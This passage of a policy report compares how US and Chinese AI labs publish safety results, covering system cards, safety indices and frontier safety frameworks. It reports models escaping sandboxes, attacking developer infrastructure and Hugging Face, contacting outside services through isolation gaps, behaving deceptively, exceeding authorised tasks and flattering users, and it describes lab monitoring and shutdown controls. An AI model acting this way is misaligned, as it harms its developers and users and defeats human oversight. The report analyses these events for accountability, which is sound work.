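Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after the card for Mythos 5.1, is worded more clearly. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production, and the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model the company evaluated. The result is unflattering, and it is incomplete because customers get the model with those safeguards on, but it gives some idea of how the model would respond to someone who stole the weights.

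### Late and missing cards in 2025

US companies started publishing safety documents on time only fairly recently. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025. It published a six-page model card about three weeks later, which contained little about dangerous capabilities, and a fuller version at the end of April. Google defended the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. But within days of that release, anyone with a free account on the Gemini app could use the model, so the label made little practical difference.

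OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model. This was partly fair, since OpenAI already had stronger models. But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than the models many customers were using, and a business planning to build a product on it needed safety results for that specific model. A month later, OpenAI published a web page with safety scores for several of its models, including GPT-4.1.

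xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, one day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X. Employees of rival labs publicly criticised xAI for launching the new model without a card. The card came out on 20 August, and it covered refusals, dishonesty, and knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The delay was 42 days, which happens to equal the median delay that SemiAnalysis found among the Chinese models whose results appeared late.

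Under SemiAnalysis' rule, all three US models would count as having a published result, but none would count as having one at launch. The delays became scandals because people expected better. Most of the Chinese releases in SemiAnalysis' count never had any published results, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed until someone counted them.

OpenAI has changed its practice since then. In December 2025 it released GPT-5.2, a modest upgrade like GPT-4.1, but this time it published a card. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* refers readers to the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards for most of OpenAI's approach to safety rather than repeating them. Google published a card with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and a separate report on the model's dangerous capabilities the same month. It was still publishing such tests in October 2026, according to Reuters' coverage of the SemiAnalysis report. xAI had a card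 ready when it launched Grok 4.1. None of this guarantees that the next release will have a card, since the same companies had also published cards before 2025.

### Smaller, older and open-weight models

A full US count would include hundreds of models that received little press coverage, though Anthropic and OpenAI do now test many of their lesser models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, states that the model does not advance the company's "capability frontier". OpenAI gave a similar reason for not writing a card for GPT-4.1. Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 anyway and found that its alignment risk was very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models, a finding that the flagship model's card would not have shown.

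OpenAI published three documents of this kind in October 2026 alone:

- OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update to two existing models. SemiAnalysis would count the updated versions as new releases, and here they have their own tests of jailbreaks, hallucinations and obedience to restrictions.
- OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats much of the flagship's behavioural testing on GPT-6.1 Terra, including how the model treats users under 18 and people in a mental health crisis.
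- OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) concerns a model for life scientists, and it concentrates on dangerous capabilities. The tests include solving problems in virology experiments and predicting how well coronaviruses could enter cells.

The two companies published at least nine cards or addenda between 30 June and 17 November 2026, covering 13 models if Fable and Mythos count separately. The nine Chinese companies together had results by launch for nine releases in more than five years. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since some of the American documents may have come out slightly after their models, but small delays would hardly affect it.

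Counting older models would lower the US rate. OpenAI published its first system card for a language model with GPT-4 in March 2023. Most models from the two years before that have, at best, a toxicity score in a research paper. Counting dated snapshots separately would lower the rate further. OpenAI offered developers versions of GPT-4o from May, August and November 2024, but published one main system card, in August, nearly three months after the original launch.

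GPT-4o also provides the best argument for counting these snapshots. An April 2025 update to the version in ChatGPT made the model so flattering that it praised obviously bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsiveness. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later admitted that its tests before launch had not specifically measured flattery. The August 2024 card could not have covered this behaviour, which began with the update.

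US labs' record looks less uniform when open-weight models are included. OpenAI did unusually thorough work on gpt-oss-120b, which it released for download in August 2025. Its researchers assumed somebody would retrain the model to do harm, so they trained one version to be as useful as possible for biological threats and another for cyberattacks. Neither version reached OpenAI's High threshold, at least with the methods and tools the researchers had at the time.

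Google's card for Gemma 3, a family of small downloadable models from March 2025, is much less detailed. It reports "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models in areas such as child safety, but gives no scores. SemiAnalysis would probably have classed it as making safety claims without figures, which would have added four failures to the American total, one for each main size of the model. Meta's card for Llama 4 has a similar weakness, since it describes testing for help with chemical and biological weapons, child exploitation and cyberattacks but mostly gives conclusions instead of results.

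The true US rate must therefore be well below 100%, but it is very unlikely to be as low as the Chinese rate of 3.6%. US companies have published results for many more models than those 13 recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, including GPT-4, several generations of Claude and most of the Gemini flagships. Even with only those 13, the companies would need about 360 releases to have a rate of 3.6%. With 60 such models, which is probably a low guess, they would need more than 1,600 releases, nearly twice the Chinese total.

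### Indices that score both countries' companies

Two research groups have scored Chinese and US companies on a single scale, though neither measured exactly what SemiAnalysis did. One is the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, it gathered evidence on 35 indicators for eight companies. A panel of eight experts then graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The overall score is a US-style grade point average, in which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

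The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on whether they disclose particular facts. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover how a company built a model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies scored an average of 41 out of 100.

| Company | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) |
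|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | 46 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | 35 |
| Google | C (2.08) | 41 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | 14 |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | Not scored |
| Meta | D (1.10) | 31 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | 32 |
| Alibaba | D− (0.98) | 26 |
| Amazon | Not scored | 39 |

On the AI Safety Index, the three Chinese companies average 1.04 and the five US companies 1.87. The largest gap between consecutive scores is between Google, third at 2.08, and xAI, fourth at 1.17. The five companies below that gap are within 0.19 points of each other, with Z.ai slightly ahead of Meta. The index is therefore better evidence of greater care at the top three companies, all from the US, than of a general difference between the two countries.

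The grades have weaknesses. They depend on the judgement of eight people who knew which company they were grading, and the institute lets companies supply information through a survey, which helps those that answer. A good system card can raise a company's grade in one or two areas, while a weak plan for controlling superhuman AI lowers it in another. No company scored above a D for existential safety, not even those with the longest system cards.

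The Transparency Index relies less on opinion, but safety is only a small part of what it measures. IBM came first with 95 points, though few would call it a leading frontier developer. A company can earn points by disclosing where it got its training data or how much energy it used, and each of those indicators counts as much as one about dangerous capabilities. This helps explain why DeepSeek finished only three points behind OpenAI and 18 ahead of xAI, even though both US companies had published far more about what their models might help an attacker do. Chinese labs often write detailed technical reports and release their weights, which earns them points on the index. This openness also suggests that their silence about safety is not part of a general habit of secrecy.

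Artificial Analysis runs the tests for its Safety Index itself, so a developer that has never published a safety result can still get a good score.

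## What Chinese labs publish with a model

Chinese developers rarely publish a separate system card. They usually publish a technical report on how they built the model and how well it does at mathematics and programming. Any safety results tend to be in a table or a few paragraphs near the end. These reports can otherwise be very good. Researchers around the world have learned from DeepSeek's how to train strong models cheaply, which makes the gaps on safety more noticeable.

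### DeepSeek's late safety report

SemiAnalysis found safety documentation at launch for DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, but none for R1, V3.1 or the V4 family. Even V3's documentation was thin. The clearest safety figure in its technical report is 87.0 in the safety category of RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two answers. A model can do this well and still give dangerous answers itself. It is unclear whether SemiAnalysis counted this figure, but its rule would allow it.

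DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025. Its launch paper gave scores on about 20 benchmarks, none of them a safety test. The paper did mention safety training when explaining why R1 scored below V3 on a set of factual questions in Chinese. The training had made R1 refuse some of the questions, and without it R1 would have scored over 70%. So DeepSeek had measured how much the safety training lowered accuracy, but it didn't publish what the training had achieved.

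The missing results appeared on 17 September 2025, when Nature published a revised version of the paper. That was 240 days after launch, compared with a median of 42 days for late results in SemiAnalysis' count. According to a Nature editorial, reviewers had pointed out the lack of safety information, and DeepSeek responded by adding a section comparing R1 with rival models.

The new section reports serious behavioural testing. DeepSeek used public benchmarks and its own questions, tested R1 in dozens of languages, and tried jailbreaks. It concluded that R1 on its own was moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 did better with DeepSeek's "risk control system", which screens conversations for suspicious keywords and has another model judge the ones it flags.

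But anyone who downloads R1 gets it without that system. DeepSeek acknowledged the problem and advised developers using open models to add similar controls. It also warned that jailbreaks could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that its reasoning ability made such plans more workable, and that further training could weaken the model's safety protections. By then, people had already downloaded the model more than ten million times.

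The safety section was also out of date when it appeared. It covered the January version of R1, but DeepSeek had updated R1 in May and released V3.1 in August. The paper contained no dangerous-capability evaluation, so readers still didn't know how much R1 could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Outsiders have since provided some of this missing safety information for newer models. For example, the Chinese safety group whose tests AsiaOne reported found that DeepSeek's latest model could exploit gaps in monitoring.

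### Z.ai's yearly results and the GLM-5.3 note

SemiAnalysis found that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was the only one of the nine developers with a published result every year since 2022. That year, Zhipu and Tsinghua University released GLM-130B, and their paper reported how often the model favoured stereotypes and how toxic its text was.

For GLM-4 in 2024 and GLM-4.5 in 2025, the company reported scores on SafetyBench, a test written mostly at Tsinghua. SafetyBench has more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, on topics such as offensive language, physical health and privacy. It is inexpensive to run, and reporting it repeatedly lets readers compare successive models. But it has the same weakness as V3's RewardBench score. A model that knows which household chemicals produce a poisonous gas will get the safety question right and could use the same knowledge to help someone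 make the gas.

Z.ai issued a capability note with GLM-5.3 in 2026. The note was a clear step forward because it covered what the model could help someone do. Antipov ranks it closest to a proper assessment.

The note must still have left out cyber risks, biological risks or loss of control. Reuters reported that no major Chinese developer had published tests of all three for a frontier model, and GLM-5.3 is one of China's strongest models.

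How hard Z.ai tried to draw out dangerous capabilities matters as much as which subjects it tested. A low score would mean little if Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with its refusals intact. OpenAI deliberately trained dangerous versions of gpt-oss-120b for its tests, and a Chinese lab that publishes weights has just as much reason to do the same.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the missing hacking data

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October 2026, about five weeks after SemiAnalysis' count closed. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the tasks it learned from by trial and error, but kept the material that taught general programming. Moonshot said it did not want its downloadable models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

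The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that, according to figures the company published, the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor had scored 33%.

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The new model still gained 48 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The released model was much better at hacking than the one it replaced, and anyone could download it once the weights came out on 4 November.

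The removal's limited effect isn't surprising, because hacking depends heavily on understanding how software works, and Moonshot wanted Kimi to be excellent at that. A user can also train the downloaded model on hacking material, which is easy to find, and may recover much of the lost performance. Removing dangerous data probably works better in biology, where more of the important knowledge is specialised and has little to do with what ordinary customers want.

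A more serious problem with Moonshot's stated aim is that the standard loosens as rival models improve. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 at its highest level of cyber danger in November 2026. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models like GPT-6.2, an open model could be extremely dangerous and still fall below it. Unlike OpenAI, Moonshot could not ban people who misused that model.

Moonshot argues that open models also help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old, neglected systems. This is a real benefit, since many hospitals and town governments can't afford a security team. But an attacker would use the same ability to find flaws in those systems, and the organisations least able to pay for security are often slow to install fixes.

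Despite these problems, Moonshot's disclosure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good example. Moonshot named the danger, explained what it had done about it, and published a result suggesting the measure was rather weak. Readers can use the published figures to dispute the decision to release the model.

Moonshot is also unlikely to have removed the data because of the SemiAnalysis report, which came out only about two weeks before Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies choose their training data long before launch. At most, the report could have affected Moonshot's decision to publicise the removal.

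### MiniMax M4

MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December 2026, half a year after its previous flagship, M3, according to TMTPost's *M4给MiniMax续命*. The company's statements about it are probably the most alarming that any Chinese developer has made about its own model. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article for the state-run Global Times, lists what M4 did during training and evaluation:

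- It broke modern encryption schemes that had passed peer review and that nobody was publicly known to have broken.
- It found and fixed numerous serious flaws in widely used open-source software without relying on published descriptions of them.
- It combined several vulnerabilities to escape from a sandbox, gain greater privileges on outside machines and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure.

MiniMax strengthened its internal security as a result. It also restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version, and it plans to offer them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions.

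*Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* ("China's MiniMax created an AI so dangerous that it attacked its own developers"; Antipov, 2026) may overstate what happened. If MiniMax instructed M4 to break out and attack its systems, the attack shows great cyber capability. If M4 attacked them while working on some other task, it also shows a failure of control, which is considerably worse. Ma's summary of MiniMax's statement doesn't make clear which happened. A system card like Anthropic's would normally include that information.

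The encryption result is similar to research that MiniMax published on 20 November about an internal model called MIM, described in CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026). MIM solved 55 of 94 previously unsolved puzzles in a public challenge based on McEliece, an encryption method meant to withstand quantum computers. It also found practical attacks on several designs that researchers had entered in competitions. MiniMax emphasised that these were not mainstream standards such as AES and RSA, which protect most banking and web traffic. The company published the attack code but did not release MIM, though qualified researchers can ask for access.

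M4's public and restricted versions resemble Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, but MiniMax has promised to release M4's weights, according to Park (2026) in *MiniMax M4 출시*. It has not given a date, and people can currently use the model only through the company's own services. The public accounts don't make clear whether MiniMax weakened the model itself or relied on filters in its service. If it weakened the model, some of the protection will survive when people download it, but filters in the service won't protect downloaded copies.

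The delay is valuable in either case because it lets outsiders test M4 while MiniMax can still fix problems or change its mind about the weights, which was impossible with R1. But only Chinese institutions will get the unrestricted version, so foreign evaluators will have to judge M4's full abilities from what MiniMax says about them.

MiniMax is also much more precise about M4's usefulness than about its dangers. Its technical report compares M4 with other models on 30 benchmarks, while Ma's account of the cyber findings has no scores or success rates. Readers can't tell whether M4 escaped the sandbox once in a thousand attempts or nearly every time. The account also has no score for the restricted public version of M4, though Moonshot provided one for Kimi.

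MiniMax's launch post lists "RSI" among the areas in which M4 leads Chinese and open models. This almost certainly means recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI. Antipov reports that early versions of M4 helped improve M4 itself. MiniMax mentions RSI in the same sentence as chip design and video production, whereas OpenAI treats such progress as a danger.

### Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu

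The four large companies published results for 11 of their 540 releases, or 2.0%, compared with 6.3% for the start-ups. Part of the difference comes from how SemiAnalysis counted. Alibaba's 2024 report on Qwen2, for instance, compared how often its largest model, GPT-4 and a French model gave harmful answers about illegal activity, fraud, pornography and privacy. It gave no such figures for the other four main sizes, which are smaller and easier to run at home.

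Alibaba then disclosed less about safety with Qwen3, whose 2025 technical report had no comparable table. Later that year it released Qwen3Guard, a separate family of models that detect harmful requests and answers. Qwen3Guard is useful to companies building on Qwen3, but most of the original Qwen3 models still had no published safety results of their own.

The large companies may also have less need to impress outsiders. Moonshot and Z.ai depend on technical reports to win over foreign researchers and developers, and those reports are an obvious place for a safety table. ByteDance and Baidu can release a new model directly in apps that already have huge numbers of users. Baidu also kept its Ernie models closed for most of the period, so it had little reason to document them for people outside the company.

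Late in 2026, Tencent announced that it had removed the hacking ability of its Hy4 model but kept its ability to defend against attacks, according to Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), a Swedish summary of reporting by the South China Morning Post. The newspaper linked the move to several hacking incidents. The removal may not have been complete, since Moonshot's Kimi still scored 81% after losing its hacking data, and attackers and defenders rely on many of the same skills. Tencent may have found a better method, but it would need to publish before-and-after scores to show this.

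Ma also names Alibaba among the companies that have reportedly introduced restrictions against misuse, but gives no details of what it did.

### Why Chinese labs disclose so little

The most obvious explanation is speed. The nine companies released an average of 12 or 13 models a month between January 2021 and mid-September 2026, and MiniMax released a smaller model, M3.1 Flash, between M3 and M4. A team working at that pace may not have time to write up its safety tests.

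But haste doesn't seem to explain the missing results very well. Companies in a hurry should publish late, and most of these never published. Only about one in 53 of the models that launched without results got them afterwards. The release totals don't fit the explanation very well either. Of the four large companies, Alibaba released the most models and had the highest disclosure rate, while Baidu released the fewest and had a rate of only 2.0%. DeepSeek also tested R1 on about 20 performance benchmarks before launch, so adding a public safety benchmark would have taken little extra work.

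The size of safety teams could matter more for difficult tests. Finding out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes biologists, careful security and perhaps a trial with volunteers, so a start-up with few specialists might reasonably struggle. Reliable figures on the safety staff of the nine companies don't seem to exist, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it counts against this explanation, because the start-ups did better than four of China's richest technology companies. A shortage of staff also can't explain why a company publishes no refusal rate, which one engineer could produce in a few days.

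Chinese developers have no legal duty to publish dangerous-capability results for frontier models. A binding rule would probably raise the publication rate within months, because companies do what Chinese regulators demand. But the lack of a legal duty doesn't explain the difference from the United States, since OpenAI published a long system card for GPT-4 in 2023 when no American law required one.

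Commercial caution is a plausible reason for withholding safety results, but it is hard to prove. A published failure can frighten customers, and a company whose rivals publish nothing has little to gain from going first. Some companies appear to have tested more than they published. In 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without releasing the results. Caution would explain that decision much better than a lack of time or staff.

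Political caution could strengthen the same habit. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes how the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos led the White House to introduce what amounted to an approval system for frontier models. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. In October, China proposed export controls on AI technology for producing malware and finding vulnerabilities. A lab that published an impressive hacking score might give regulators a reason to keep its model from foreign customers.

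The labs' recent behaviour is some evidence against this. Moonshot published its hacking scores about a week after the proposed controls, and MiniMax announced that M4 had broken out of a sandbox. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang had already publicly told Elon Musk that China would match Mythos by the end of the year. None of them was hiding how capable Chinese AI had become. But by late October regulators were openly worried about hacking, and announcing a restriction may have become the cautious thing to do.

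The best-supported explanation is that hardly anyone with influence over these companies was asking for safety results. Customers wanted high performance and low prices, and Chinese regulators mostly cared about what chatbots said to the public. When Nature's reviewers did ask, DeepSeek produced a respectable safety section. The company already had the staff and ability to write one, and evidently didn't think the results were too damaging to publish.

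### Would the newer models raise the count?

The models released since September would add at most a few tenths of a percentage point to SemiAnalysis' 3.6%. Whether they would all count depends on how strictly one applies its rule.

| Model | Launch | What the developer disclosed | Would it count as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Late October 2026 | Hacking-test scores and the data it removed | Yes |
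| Tencent, Hy4 | Early November 2026 | Removal of hacking ability | Probably not without a score |
| MiniMax, M4 | 3 December 2026 | Cyber capabilities and restrictions on the public version | Arguably |

Any update must also include the models released without results. At the average pace since 2021, the nine companies would have released about 35 models between 15 September and 8 December 2026, bringing the total to about 892. If all three models in the table counted and none of the others did, the overall rate would rise to 3.8%. If only Kimi counted, it would stay at 3.6%. The companies have probably been releasing models faster than their long-term average, which would lower both figures slightly.

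The rate for publishing results at launch would rise from 1.1% to about 1.3% if all three counted. DeepSeek's risk policy of 3 December would not affect either rate, because it contains general commitments and no test results for a particular model.

The new disclosures matter more for launch documents that cover cyber or biological capabilities, which are the rarest kind. SemiAnalysis found only three over more than five years. Kimi K3.1 Pro and M4 would add two more in less than three months. Both new documents are about cyberattacks, and biological risks remain almost undocumented. The Decoder reported that Tencent's AI chief has said AI-made bioweapons are coming, but the restriction Tencent announced for Hy4 covered only hacking.

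## Safety frameworks and decisions to release a model

Moonshot, Tencent and MiniMax each decided what to restrict in one of its models. A safety framework is supposed to settle such questions before a company has spent heavily on a model and promised it to customers. All seven of the main US developers have a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve, more than half of them from these US developers. The list includes companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. DeepSeek appears to be the first of the nine Chinese developers to publish a framework, with its policy of 3 December 2026.

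### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a good example of how a lab applies its safety framework. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, names categories of risk, including cybersecurity, and sets thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at the Critical cyber level as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be that capable. It ran more evaluations and announced on 1 September that Astra had met the threshold.

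The rating determined which safeguards Astra needed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its monitoring and containment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

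At the approval stage, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI released the model and its system card together on 3 September, two days after the public announcement of the Critical rating.

The process has six parts: a risk category, a threshold, an evaluation, safeguards, approval and publication. The weakest is usually the judgement that the safeguards are good enough. A company can measure how often a model breaks into a practice network, but it cannot directly test whether its filters and monitoring will stop every serious attacker for the next year.

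*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks and found commitments so vague that readers would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept them. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic adopted the first of these policies in September 2023. The policy originally committed Anthropic to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but the company withdrew that commitment in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, the reasoning was that the world ends up less safe if one lab stops while its rivals race ahead.

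The third version of the policy, from the same month, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The argument about rivals has some merit, but it excuses every lab that isn't clearly ahead from delaying, which could mean all of them if the race is close.

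The thresholds still affect which safeguards a model gets. Anthropic kept strong biological safeguards on the public Fable 5.1 because Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, the lower of the two levels of chemical and biological danger. The higher level, CB-2, would have called for stronger protection.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the main decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust review those decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which examined the previous version of the policy. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its board, so they have more power than most outside advisers.

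Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining its models' capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. These reports are a useful addition to system cards because risks can grow between launches, as more people use a model or the company gives it more access to internal systems. METR has criticised the evidence in the report covering July 2026.

Anthropic has since postponed training its next generation of models anyway, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its safeguards, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but without the old promise, outsiders have less reason to expect it to do the same next time.

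### OpenAI's overlapping policies

OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The harms it addresses include any single incident in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

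OpenAI's policy has three tiers for most risks. A model reaches the second biological tier if it gives a novice trying to make a known threat meaningfully more help than unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 would. OpenAI chose a fixed date, so the threshold doesn't rise each time a rival releases a better model.

Some of OpenAI's other rules are also sensible. It treats a model's score in a dangerous-capability evaluation as a minimum estimate of its abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. OpenAI won't deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable. If the risk is acceptable, it records its reasons and what might invalidate them. It publishes details of the assessment in a system card or similar document at launch.

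The policy is much weaker on manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects to address much of it by monitoring models after release. The loss-of-control tiers are also exploratory, except for self-improvement. The final decision about any threshold is a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, which is reasonable when the tests are imperfect but hard for outsiders to check.

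*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after a research model escaped its test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considers the original framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. OpenAI was still using the High and Critical ratings when it released GPT-6.2 in November.

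The most detailed account of OpenAI's current practice is OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes its three stages:

- In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's alignment. Training runs without internet access.
- In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests alignment first and monitors all use.
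- In external deployment, OpenAI adds more safety tests and publishes a system card. Outside evaluators also test the most capable models.

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. This improves on frameworks that cover only public release, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal evaluation.

OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, when a research agent found a gap in its isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected the message within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company's new controls stop a job automatically if monitoring shows that a model has reached the internet. When staff order a halt, the model's output stops within 35 seconds.

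These measures require far more resources than testing. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring adds an overhead of about 20% in computing power. OpenAI also wants developers to document why a frontier training run is safe before they continue it. However, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, which are structured arguments like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants, as a goal the company has not reached.

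### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

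This is the clearest public case of a lab's own standard stopping the release of a flagship. The decision also put OpenAI behind schedule. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the planned date. Anthropic launched a new flagship in the meantime.

The model's behaviour, not its capability rating, stopped the release. OpenAI had sold GPT-6 Astra despite rating it Critical for cybersecurity, because it judged the safeguards sufficient. Companies usually respond to a high capability rating by adding safeguards and releasing the model anyway. Deception is harder to address this way because OpenAI relies heavily on alignment once a model is in public use, and filters designed to catch malicious users may miss a model that exceeds its instructions while doing ordinary work.

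But it is hard to tell how strict the standard was, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or the scores it needed to pass. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though, according to its model card, it was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra in some ways. Perhaps GPT-6.1 was much worse, or perhaps OpenAI was more confident in its monitoring by November. Outsiders could judge how strict the standard was if they had both models' scores.

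Companies get no credit for withholding a model in a count like SemiAnalysis', which includes only released models. Chinese companies may also have withheld models without anyone outside knowing.

### Google DeepMind and the other US companies

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. Google tests models for signs that they are approaching these levels. When a model reaches one, Google reviews whether the safeguards are adequate before launch and, for some risks, before large-scale internal use.

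The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) dates version 3.0 of Google's framework to 22 September 2025. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) credited Google with extending the framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use. But it said it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of executives, and it called for measurable thresholds and an independent audit. It also urged Google to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments", a kind of promise that Anthropic has also weakened.

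Google's promises about publication are fairly weak. Google says in its framework that it aims to inform the authorities if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that its safeguards don't address. It has published more than it promised, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro.

Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI have their own frameworks, and the institute noted in its July index that Meta's newest one was more detailed. xAI's August 2025 framework is unusual because it sets numerical limits. One of them, which requires a model to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure, is easy to check but very lenient.

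### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its internal risk policy in the Transparency Center on its website. The company says it will continue to release open weights, which it argues help researchers, let outsiders inspect models and allow users to keep data on their own computers. The policy is meant to help it decide which models are safe enough to release with open weights.

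DeepSeek's policy covers the same four risks as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, according to the Beijing News article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026). Its examples include self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and power-seeking. That list follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI almost item by item, so DeepSeek probably wrote the policy partly with European regulators in mind.

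For each risk, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level. Separating ability from tendency is useful because, in 刘's example, a model that could deceive people but shows no tendency to do so poses a different problem from one that deceives them regularly.

DeepSeek approves a model's online service and the release of its weights separately. For every model it plans to release openly, it will run tests in all four risk areas without its service-side safeguards. This addresses the main weakness in R1's safety results.

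The test may still be too easy to pass, because it leaves in place the refusals DeepSeek trained into the model. Training dangerous versions on purpose, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, is a better guide to what an attacker could do with open weights.

DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier for each risk by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models available through an API. 程 (2026) gives the most detailed account of the tiers in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek just rewrote the rules: not every model can be open-sourced").

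| Tier | The model's level for a given risk | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
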